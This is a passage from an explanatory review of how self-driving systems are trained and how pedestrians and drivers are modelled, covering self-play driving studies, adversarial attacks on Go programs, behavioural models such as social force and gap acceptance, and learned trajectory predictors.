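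Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they did all their work in simulation and mostly left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses perception by training on simulated camera views instead of lists of objects. *SHRED* (2026) points out that everyone in Gigaflow moves according to the same bicycle-like equations, so a pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle. *SHRED* instead trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate movement rules and rewards for each.

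### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu in Estonia to train similar programs on a detailed map of the city, where the researchers hope to use one in a real car. Their programs scored between 17 and 30 on the three CARLA route sets, while Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less practice. The scores also exaggerate the difference. In most of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the light had changed after the car crossed the line, which their simulator allowed and CARLA did not.

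In one experiment, two copies of the better program approached a junction, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it was supposed to give way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 of these encounters, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the program, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 encounters.

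The copies had found a way to coordinate that worked perfectly among themselves but had almost nothing to do with the priority rule. If one of these cars pulled out of a side road in front of a human who expected it to wait, the human would have to brake hard or crash into it. Sisask and colleagues had deliberately given no reward for respecting the lines, so training did not favour the human rule over any other that avoided collisions.

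The program also treated pedestrians oddly. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across in front of them in 15%, and drove across behind them in the other 71%. This may be because the pedestrians in its training followed fixed paths. Passing close behind someone is fairly safe if they never slow down or turn back, but real pedestrians sometimes do.

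Explicit rewards don't always solve the problem either. The program lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven around the line.

### Adding a little human driving

If self-play can't discover which convention people use, engineers can supply some evidence of it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used 30 minutes of recorded driving. They first trained a network to imitate the recordings, then trained a second program by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation. The second program tried to maximise its reward minus

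$$\lambda \sum_{a} \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitation takes action $a$ in the current situation, $\pi(a)$ is the program's own probability for that action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when $\tau$ and $\pi$ agree. If people at a certain junction yield 90% of the time, a program that yields 10% of the time gets a sum of about 1.76, while one that yields 80% of the time gets about 0.04. The penalty therefore hardly restricts a program that drives roughly as people do, but it strongly discourages an entirely different convention.

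The researchers used 10,000 new traffic scenes to test this program and one trained by plain self-play. In some tests, copies of the program controlled every vehicle, and in others it controlled one vehicle while the rest replayed recorded human driving. The program trained by plain self-play had collisions in 8.94% of cases among copies of itself and 27.30% among the replayed vehicles. The penalty reduced these rates to 6.40% and 14.65%.

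Part of the increase among humans comes from the test, because a replayed driver will run into a car that is just a second slower than the original. Much of the rest may come from too little practice, since the programs had trained on only 200 traffic scenes, for about 140 million simulation steps.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This time they also separately counted the collisions that were the program's fault.

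| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Of which at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| With 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| With 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only, 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Plain self-play did much better than in 2024, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the simulator and the choice of test vehicle had also changed. Adding a small amount of human data still cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. With plain self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a program with human data. The programs with human data also kept longer distances and yielded more often at junctions. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish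 a scene, compared with 38 for plain self-play.

The last row shows why imitation alone isn't enough. The imitation program, which had never practised with partners that responded to it, had few at-fault collisions among replayed humans but collided with copies of itself in 6.1% of scenes.

Ten minutes of human data was too little, and raised total collisions with replayed humans to 3.9%. The programs with more data left the road in over 1% of the replay scenes, about twice as often as plain self-play. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although in some of these a replayed driver cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results carry over to real roads.

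*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the reference instead of a small sample. Either reference can only correct conventions that appear in the recordings. Half an hour of driving contains plenty of lane keeping and a fair number of junctions, but probably not rare events such as someone climbing out of a parked van's window.

The replay tests also leave the central question of the crossing game unanswered. A replayed pedestrian goes or yields as she did in the recording, so only the car has to adjust. A real pedestrian also adjusts to the car, so they can both stop, both start and both stop again. Only tests with people who respond can show how often that happens. The *Overcooked* study ran such tests with 60 people, but none of these driving studies did.

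### Does a closed game at least make a program robust?

Driving lacks the minimax guarantee because it isn't a zero-sum game. Go is zero-sum and has complete rules, so a program that plays it far better than any human might seem safe from surprises.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program that becomes superhuman by practising against itself can still have serious weaknesses. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It didn't play Go well, but it steered the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders.

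The best-known version is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounds it, while KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training to defend against the attack.

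Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to train the program on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack. The second was to train a new attacker, train the defender against it, and repeat. The third was to use a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same cyclic one.

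None of this contradicts von Neumann's theorem, which applies only to a policy that is exactly an equilibrium. How far a policy $x$ falls short is called its exploitability:

$$e(x) = v - \min_y u(x, y)$$

Exploitability is the gap between the value of the game, $v$, and the policy's average payoff against its most damaging opponent. The gap is zero for an equilibrium policy. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the game is fair and $v = 0$. KataGo lost more than 97% of its games against the attacker, so its average payoff was below −0.94 and its exploitability was above 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A program can therefore beat every human in ordinary play and still be almost as exploitable as one that loses every game.

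Self-play rewards a program for beating opponents like itself, so the program learns most about the positions that such opponents produce. It doesn't measure how badly a different opponent could exploit the program's flaws. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one unusual type of position, which turns up once in a million games against copies of itself. Fixing this flaw would hardly change its results in training, but an opponent who knows how to reach that position can win nearly every time.

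A program that beats its older versions isn't necessarily getting closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to a newer version that always plays paper. That version loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock again. Every version beats the one before, but each also loses every round to some opponent. Training methods can avoid this simple cycle by mixing in old opponents, but in a game with $10^{170}$ positions nobody can check every possible opponent.

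Go should be one of the easier places to get this right. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because Go programs are already very strong and learn against opponents trying to beat them. KataGo could represent every position in the ring-of-stones attack and generate every legal move, but it evaluated some of those positions badly, so a complete model of the game doesn't guarantee good decisions.

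KataGo's 97% loss rate doesn't predict how often self-driving cars will fail, because the attacker practised specifically against KataGo and gained from its blunders, whereas pedestrians have strong reason to avoid being hit. But in both Go and driving, a good average record is weak evidence of how a system will handle rare situations, and a large fleet will meet many such situations without anyone searching for them.

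Engineers can borrow the attacker's method by training simulated pedestrians to cause collisions that a careful driver would avoid, then fixing the driving failures they find. But the search can only find movements that the simulator can produce, and Gigaflow's pedestrians can't stumble, drop their shopping or lean out to look for a bus.

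## How are pedestrians and drivers modelled as decision makers?

Many models of road users explain behaviour using a few numbers that describe a person's preferences, such as how fast a pedestrian likes to walk or how much a driver cares about delaying other people. Engineers can use these models to simulate people, and a self-driving car's planner can use them to predict what people nearby will do. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic usually predict movement without such numbers, which makes their mistakes harder to explain.

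### Walking as a response to forces

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe a pedestrian as if forces were pushing and pulling her along. These forces aren't physical. They represent her motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. In slightly simplified form, her acceleration is

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{v^0\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{people}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{walls}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{attractions}} + \text{random variation}$$

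The first term represents a pedestrian walking towards her destination. The shortest route there lies in direction $\mathbf{e}$, $v^0$ is the speed she likes to walk at, $\mathbf{v}$ is her present velocity, and $\tau$ sets how quickly she adjusts her velocity to the one she wants, $v^0\mathbf{e}$. Helbing and Molnár used an average preferred speed of 1.34 metres per second and a $\tau$ of half a second, so someone starting from rest gets close to their preferred speed in under two seconds.

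The next two terms push her away from other people and from walls, and they weaken rapidly with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's values, a wall pushes her back at 0.34 m/s² from one metre away and at 4.1 m/s² from half a metre. If she walks straight at a wall, she stops about 0.6 metres from it, where the push cancels the pull of her destination. The attraction term covers friends, street artists and shop windows. Anything outside a 200-degree field of view has half the usual effect.

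Helbing and Molnár chose parameter values compatible with measurements of pedestrians, then checked whether the model produced patterns seen in real crowds. Simulated pedestrians walking in both directions along a 10-metre-wide walkway formed about four lanes. At a narrow door, groups from the two sides took turns, although the simulated pedestrians did not plan to. These results are good evidence about how crowds move but weak evidence about how any one person behaves, because quite different individual habits might produce the same lanes.

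The model also covers only simple, familiar situations, in which Helbing and Molnár thought people react almost automatically. They treated the choice of destination as a separate problem, so the model can describe how the woman at the kerb will walk once she has decided to cross, but not whether she will decide to. Planners such as PORCA infer her destination from her movements, which works less well for a child chasing a ball or a man pacing on the phone. The attraction term could keep groups such as families together, but Helbing and Molnár left it out of their simulations, so their results don't show how a parent moves when a child runs back.

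The original model had no cars in it, and adding a car as one more thing to avoid can go badly wrong. *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning* (Dang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, gives the example of a pedestrian between an approaching car and another walker, who is closer but moving away. Because force depends only on distance in the model, the walker's force is stronger and pushes the pedestrian towards the car. Dang's version adjusts each force for speed, direction and the pedestrian's uncertainty, so that the car has the larger effect.

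### Deciding whether a gap is long enough

Gap acceptance models describe the decision to cross. In the simplest version, a pedestrian crosses if the next car will take longer to arrive than her critical gap, the shortest time gap she will accept. A rough estimate of this gap is the time she needs to cross plus a safety margin. A 7-metre road takes 5.2 seconds to cross at 1.34 metres per second, so with a one-second margin her critical gap is 6.2 seconds. Researchers usually record which gaps people accept and refuse, then fit a curve that gives the probability of crossing for each gap length.

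Seconds may be the wrong thing to measure, since people tend to go by the car's distance. Crosato and colleagues describe research that may explain this, which suggests that pedestrians judge an approaching car by how quickly its image expands. A car of width $w$ at distance $d$ takes up an angle of about $w/d$. If its speed is $v$ and it will arrive in $T = d/v$ seconds, this angle grows at a rate of

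$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{wv}{d^2} = \frac{w}{dT}$$

When a car 1.8 metres wide is three seconds away, the angle it takes up in a pedestrian's view grows by about 1.0 degrees per second at 25 miles per hour but only 0.6 at 40, so the faster car looks less urgent. A model that uses the same critical gap in seconds for all speeds would therefore underestimate how many people step out in front of fast cars.

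Waiting has a less predictable effect. Crosato and colleagues report that heavy traffic can lead people to accept shorter gaps, because refusing one means a longer wait. But they also cite substantial evidence that people who tend to wait are more cautious and less likely to accept a risky gap. Programming the critical gap to shrink with every second of waiting might therefore improve predictions on one street and worsen them on another.

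Dang studied both sides of the decision by putting a driver in a driving simulator and a pedestrian in virtual reality on the same simulated street. The car's distance and acceleration most influenced whether pedestrians crossed. The pedestrian's speed and distance from the car strongly influenced whether drivers gave way. A fixed critical gap doesn't account for this exchange, because it depends on when the car will arrive and not on whether the car has begun to slow down. However, virtual cars can't hurt anyone, so people may accept gaps in the laboratory that they would refuse on a real street.

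Gap acceptance also requires the pedestrian to have looked at the gap. Somebody reading a message may step out without judging it, and a young child may judge it badly. In a group, one person often picks the gap and the others follow, so the last person across may take a gap she would have refused alone. The curve also depends on local custom. Where drivers normally brake for anyone who steps out, people can sensibly enter gaps that would be far too short elsewhere.

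### Following the car in front

The driver behind the self-driving car mainly has to choose a speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out the Intelligent Driver Model, which gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

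- $v$ is the driver's speed and $v_0$ is the speed she would choose on an empty road.
- $s$ is the gap to the car in front and $s^*$ is the gap she would like.
- $s_0$ is the gap she leaves in stationary traffic, and $T$ is the time gap she keeps when moving.
- $\Delta v$ is the speed at which she is closing in on the car ahead.
- $a$ is her maximum acceleration and $b$ is the braking she finds comfortable.
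- $\delta$ controls how her acceleration tails off as she approaches $v_0$. Treiber and colleagues set it to 4.

On an empty road the last term in the bracket disappears, and the driver speeds up until $v$ equals $v_0$. In traffic she brakes if the gap is too small for her speed, and much harder if the gap is also closing quickly.

Treiber and colleagues used 1.6 seconds for $T$, 0.73 m/s² for $a$ and 1.67 m/s² for $b$. Suppose the driver behind is 20 metres from the self-driving car, travelling at 10 m/s, and would like to do 13 m/s. If $s_0$ is 2 metres and both cars are moving at the same speed, she wants a gap of 18 metres and slows slightly, at 0.1 m/s². If the self-driving car drops to 6 m/s, her preferred gap doubles to 36 metres and she brakes at 1.9 m/s². Before the self-driving car slows for the woman at the kerb, its planner can use this calculation to estimate how braking will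 affect the driver behind.

Treiber and colleagues used data from detectors in the surface of German motorways to examine about 100 occasions when traffic broke down. They reproduced the different kinds of jam fairly well in simulations by varying only $T$. But the detectors supplied one-minute averages, and the simulated drivers were identical and stayed in one lane, so the results are better evidence about how jams form than about what a particular driver will do.

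Treiber and colleagues list the absence of accidents among the model's advantages. This is reasonable for studying traffic jams, but a planner that uses the model to decide whether it can brake safely will always calculate that the driver behind stops in time, because the formula assumes she responds instantly and puts no limit on how hard she can brake. A real driver who looks at her phone for two seconds at this speed travels 20 metres before she starts to brake. A drunk driver may also react late. Engineers can add delays and lapses of attention to the model, but then they need to know how often these happen, which they can't work out from motorway detector averages.

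### Noisy choices

So far, the woman at the kerb either crosses or waits, depending on which side of a threshold she is on. A planner needs probabilities. The noisy-rational model supplies them by assuming that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person choosing, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the most valuable option. Suppose crossing has a value of 1 to her and waiting has a value of 0. If $\beta = 2$, she crosses with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 88%. If $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is 62%. At $\beta = 0$ it is 50%, and at very high values of $\beta$ she almost always crosses.

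This model is attractive partly because it predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If a car is so close that crossing has a value of −10, a pedestrian with $\beta = 0.5$ steps out only 0.7% of the time.

That is also why the model handles distraction badly. If the woman hasn't noticed the car, she still values crossing at 1, and the probability that she steps out is 62% rather than 0.7%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the predicted probability to 38%, but it would also imply that she crosses an empty road only about half the time. A separate hidden variable for whether she has seen the car describes her much better, because her choices are consistent with her mistaken belief that the road is clear. Alcohol is harder to represent because it can impair both a person's judgement of the traffic and the consistency of their choices.

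The probabilities also depend on how the engineer divides up the options. With $\beta = 0.5$, if walking across and running across count as two options, each worth 1, the total probability of crossing rises from 62% to 77%, although nothing about the woman or the street has changed.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Researchers infer what pedestrians and drivers value from what they do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. They write the value of an action as a weighted sum of things people might care about, such as delay, comfort and distance from other road users. Then they search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* to learn drivers' values from recorded motorway traffic, using the noisy-rational formula without a separate $\beta$.

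Suppose 88 of 100 people cross when the gap is seven seconds, and 62 of 100 cross when it is six. Under the noisy-rational model, the natural logarithm of the odds of crossing (the log odds) equals $\beta$ times the difference in value between crossing and waiting. The log odds are $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2.0, for the seven-second gap and about 0.5 for the six-second gap, so the extra second adds about 1.5. If every second adds the same amount, about 27% of people should cross when the gap is five seconds.

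But researchers can estimate only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value from these numbers. People may like the six-second gap less, or they may like it just as much but choose less consistently because it is harder to judge. Both explanations fit the observations equally well, so researchers have to choose between them by assumption, usually by fixing $\beta$. If some of the people who crossed never looked at the traffic, researchers using this method will also mistake their inattention for a willingness to take risks.

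A planner with a model of how people choose can also learn about the street from their behaviour. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of a driver who sees cars in the next lane slow down and stop, and infers that a pedestrian may be crossing out of view. Suppose the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 2%, and the driver in the next lane brakes 90% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't. When that driver brakes, the chance rises to 27%, which is enough reason to slow down.

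### Guessing how far ahead other people think

In the crossing game from the previous section, each person's best choice depends on what the other will do. An equilibrium requires everyone to predict everyone else correctly. Level-k models drop this requirement and limit how many steps of reasoning each person takes.

A level-0 road user ignores the other road user and goes. A level-1 road user expects to meet a level-0 one, and so yields. A level-2 road user expects the other to yield, and so goes. When a level-1 car meets a level-2 pedestrian, this works well because the car waits and the pedestrian crosses. But if both are at level 1 they wait for each other, and if both are at level 2 they collide. Giving the car more steps of reasoning doesn't make the encounter safer unless the car is right about how many steps the pedestrian takes.

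Dang uses a more flexible version, a quantal cognitive hierarchy. "Quantal" means people choose noisily, as in the formula above, and "hierarchy" means each person considers a mixture of less sophisticated opponents instead of only the level immediately below. The car also revises its estimate of the pedestrian's reasoning as it drives. In simulations of a junction without traffic lights, the car reproduced key patterns in how people had driven in the virtual-reality experiment and drove more smoothly than they had.

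That comparison supports the model more as a way to control a car than as an account of what pedestrians think. A woman waiting at the kerb may be at level 1, at level 2 and very cautious, or waiting for a friend. The assumed behaviour of level-0 people is also somewhat arbitrary, and every higher level depends on it. If level-0 pedestrians always stood still, level-1 cars would go and the whole sequence would change.

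Real road users can also avoid guessing by communicating. A driver who flashes her headlights or waves somebody across settles who goes first, so neither person has to work out how deeply the other is thinking. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging and crossing as quick negotiations in which people communicate by moving, honking and signalling, and argues that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how these negotiations unfold. A model that included gestures would also have to include local custom, because a wave can mean "go ahead" in one place and "thank you" in another.

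### How much drivers care about each other

Drivers often slow down to let somebody in even though it delays them. Schwarting and colleagues represent this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. In an encounter between two drivers, the first driver's overall value is

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\,r_2$$

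where $r_1$ is her own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and the angle $\varphi$ is her orientation. At 0° she considers only herself. At 45° she gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90° she considers only the other driver. At −45° she is competitive and tries to come out ahead. In psychological studies, Schwarting and colleagues report, about half of people are prosocial, which corresponds to roughly 45°, and about 40% are individualistic, close to 0°.

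Suppose letting another car merge delays a driver by 1 unit and benefits the other driver by 2. At an angle of 0°, she values letting it in at −1, so she closes the gap. At 45°, she values it at about 0.7, so she opens the gap. Her choice changes at about 27°, where her weighted loss equals the other driver's weighted gain.

To estimate a driver's angle, the software predicts her trajectory for many angles and gives more weight to the angles whose predictions match what she does. Each prediction is an equilibrium of a game in which each driver maximises their own version of $g$. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101.

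| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Other cars are obstacles that keep to their lane | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The paper's main result, a 25% reduction in error, compares the last row with the first. Part of that reduction comes from the game alone, and estimating the angle cuts the remaining error by about 20%. These are squared errors, so a 25% reduction means that the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions falls by only about 13%. This is still a useful improvement, since the angle adds just one number per driver.

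But the number isn't much like a personality trait. In one merge, the driver in the through lane looked selfish at two seconds, prosocial at five, when she dropped back, and selfish again once the other car was in. Drivers joining the motorway also looked more competitive than those already on it, but this may be due more to running out of lane than to their personalities. The estimate is informative only while the two drivers are affecting each other, so the car can't learn much about a driver's character before it needs that information.

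*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises a more basic problem. The formula requires separate rewards for each driver, but avoiding a crash benefits both. A driver who brakes to avoid one may be considerate or may only want to protect her car, and her braking looks the same either way. The formula also doesn't account for local custom. If everyone in a town takes turns at a merge, even selfish drivers will appear prosocial there.

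Designers can also set the angle for the self-driving car. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses values between 0° and 90° for a car that meets a pedestrian, so that the car gives way when necessary to avoid danger. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the car might become more competitive when merging. A competitive angle rewards the car for making the other driver worse off, so safety would have to come from separate limits on what the car may do.

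### People who know the car is automated

Most of the data behind these models come from people dealing with human drivers. The same people may act differently once they know that a computer is driving and that it will stop for them.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game called crosswalk chicken. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, so she usually waits. An automated car is sober and attentive, and is designed to avoid risks and obey the law. If she knows this, she has little reason to wait. The abstract, quoted in *Dear Reader*, concludes that pedestrians "will be able to behave with impunity".

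With the made-up payoffs of the crossing game, a pedestrian does better by crossing than by waiting whenever the probability that the car keeps going is below about 2%. She should therefore wait if the car has a human driver and 5% of human drivers would keep going, but cross if it is automated and only one automated car in a thousand would. Her choice can change because her belief about the car has changed, even if her values and her $\beta$ stay the same.

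In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) suggests this could encourage cities to build neighbourhoods around walking. It could also make automated cars very slow, and he imagines Manhattan in 2050 gridlocked despite its self-driving cars.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the car must have room to stop. Even an automated car needs about 14.5 metres at 25 miles per hour if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Second, pedestrians must be able to recognise an automated car. Millard-Ball accepts that people may keep waiting while human-driven and automated cars share the road and they can't tell them apart, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Third, people must be willing to be rude. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* points out that exploiting a cautious car is worthwhile only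 if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of breaking social rules. Someone who is late and alone may step out, but may wait if there is a police officer on the corner.

Millard-Ball's conclusion came from a model, and he told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he had not tried stepping in front of an automated car himself. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* provides some experimental support, although it tested drivers in a laboratory simulator rather than pedestrians on a street. The participants were told that the automated cars drove defensively. They valued their options differently when they met an automated car, and this difference showed up in their brain activity but only partly in how they drove.

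Evidence from real streets is mixed. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty, then filmed people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most encounters went smoothly, and people had trouble mainly when the car moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. This counts against the idea that people immediately take advantage of an empty driver's seat. But it provides little evidence about Millard-Ball's prediction, which is about what people do once they have learned from experience that the car always stops.

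Some people have learned that driverless cars will stop for them. In 2024, a passenger in San Francisco posted a video of men standing in front of her driverless Waymo taxi to ask for her phone number while the car waited. But blocking a car to harass somebody is different from crossing a little early, and one video can't show how common either is. A better test would compare how often people step out in front of automated and human-driven cars at the same crossings, for long enough to show whether the difference grows.

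Designers may also change people's behaviour by giving cars displays that replace a driver's gestures. Crosato and colleagues report that pedestrians understood flashing headlights better than an unfamiliar band of lights, and that the words "OK TO CROSS" had a stronger effect than "STOPPING". Pedestrians who trust a display too much may pay less attention to whether the car is slowing down, which is dangerous if the display fails.

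If people do adapt, a fleet of automated cars will gradually make its own models of pedestrians out of date. A critical gap measured with human drivers would be too long, so the planner would predict that people will wait at gaps they have learned to take. Engineers could refit the model to newer recordings, but a car that predicts people will step out will slow down earlier, which gives them even less reason to wait.

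## What do learned predictors forecast, and how well?

Engineers build most current predictors by training a neural network on recordings of traffic. Each training example gives the network the first part of a recording, and the network forecasts the next few seconds. Training then adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to what actually happened. The recording already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it by hand.

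### From recent movement to several futures

To forecast what the woman at the kerb will do, the network typically receives her position, speed, direction and size over the last second or so, and the same for everyone nearby. It also receives traffic light states and a map made of short line segments. Older networks took all this as an image-like grid, but Hagedorn and colleagues report a clear trend towards lists of objects, which make it easier to represent how one road user affects another.

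One part of the network, the encoder, condenses the scene into a set of numbers. Another part, the decoder, turns those numbers into several trajectories with a probability for each. Many networks treat each trajectory as the centre of a bell-shaped spread of positions, so the probability density of a future $y$ is

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(y_t \mid \hat{y}_{k,t}, \Sigma_{k,t})$$

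Here $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the position of trajectory $k$ at time $t$, $\Sigma_{k,t}$ is the spread around that position, and $p_k$ is the trajectory's probability. The forecast for the woman might be a 70% chance that she waits, a 25% chance that she crosses and a 5% chance that she walks away along the pavement.

Training such a network is awkward because each recorded scene has only one future. Suppose half the cars at a T-junction turn left and half turn right. A network that outputs a single trajectory and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two, a path straight ahead where there is no road.

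The usual remedy is winner-take-all training. The network proposes many trajectories, and training improves only the one closest to what happened and raises its probability, so different trajectories specialise in different manoeuvres. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that networks of this type often propose 64 trajectories, which software then narrows down to five or six.

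### Recordings of traffic and of intentions

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which researchers widely use to train and compare predictors. It contains about 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours, from six American cities. In the standard test, a predictor receives one second of movement and forecasts the next eight.

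Cars mostly drive straight ahead at a steady speed, and a network learns very little from that. So Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger collection of driving data for situations such as merges, unprotected turns and close encounters. At least one pedestrian appears in 57% of the scenes they selected. A separate interactive test requires forecasts for two road users who affect each other. In its validation set, 77.5% of these pairs are two vehicles and 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian.

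The basic object data represents a pedestrian as a moving box with a position, size, direction and speed. A network trained only on these boxes can't use the fact that the woman has looked up from her phone.

PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), a dataset from York University in Toronto, contains video from a car's camera, with labels for what pedestrians were doing, such as looking towards the traffic. People also watched the clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. This separates intention from action, since somebody may want to cross but wait for a gap. However, the intention labels are onlookers' opinions and may not match what the pedestrians actually wanted.

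### Separate and joint forecasts

Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and each is equally likely to go first. A predictor that treats them separately gives each a 50% chance of going. Each forecast is correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong probabilities for what the two cars do together. The joint figures below are made up.

| Outcome | Separate forecasts multiplied | Realistic joint forecast |
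|---|---|---|
| Both go | 25% | 1% |
| Only the first car goes | 25% | 49% |
| Only the second car goes | 25% | 49% |
| Both wait | 25% | 1% |

A third car whose planner used the middle column would predict a crash at one junction in four. It might brake hard unnecessarily or wait for a collision that doesn't happen.

Joint prediction gives probabilities to combinations of movements, which soon become too numerous to list. Ettinger and colleagues tested it on pairs of road users by training the same basic network to predict their movements either separately or jointly. For interacting vehicles, the average error over eight seconds was 4.16 metres with separate training and 3.81 metres with joint training. Over three seconds there was no difference, probably because a car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be that soon.

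### Generating movement step by step

A language model writes a sentence by repeatedly choosing a next word, taking into account the words so far. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, applied this method to traffic at Waymo. Their network generates everyone's movement together:

1. For each road user, the network gives a probability to each of 169 possible movements over the next half second. These combine 13 options along each of two axes, and one of the 169 means "carry on as before".
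2. The software draws one movement at random for each road user, according to those probabilities.
3. The network takes these movements into account and gives new probabilities for the following half second.
4. After 16 rounds, the software has a trajectory of eight seconds for everyone.

In symbols, if $A_t$ is the set of movements at step $t$, $a_t^n$ is the movement of road user $n$, and $S$ is the scene at the start,

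$$p(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Within one step, the road users move independently, so both cars at the junction may start at once. In the next step, each car's movement depends on what the other has just done, so one of them will usually brake. Real drivers also react with a delay. Seff and colleagues note that an unimpaired driver generally needs at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car in front brakes.

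One run produces one possible future, so the software repeats the process hundreds of times, groups similar results and estimates each group's probability from its share of the runs. Seff and colleagues also tested a version in which road users did not react to each other's movements after the start. Its forecasts put two road users in the same place 4.0% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the joint version, and both rates are far higher than the real collision rate.

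*UniMotion* (2026) cites several other models built on this idea, including Trajeglish, SMART and BehaviorGPT. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use a network that generates a sequence of complete futures. Each future depends on those before it, which discourages near-duplicates. A version of the network won Waymo's interaction prediction challenge in 2025.

### A perfect score with the wrong probability

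Researchers often score predictors by the best-of-K displacement error, also known as minADE. It measures the average distance between what happened and the closest of the $K$ trajectories in the forecast:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert$$

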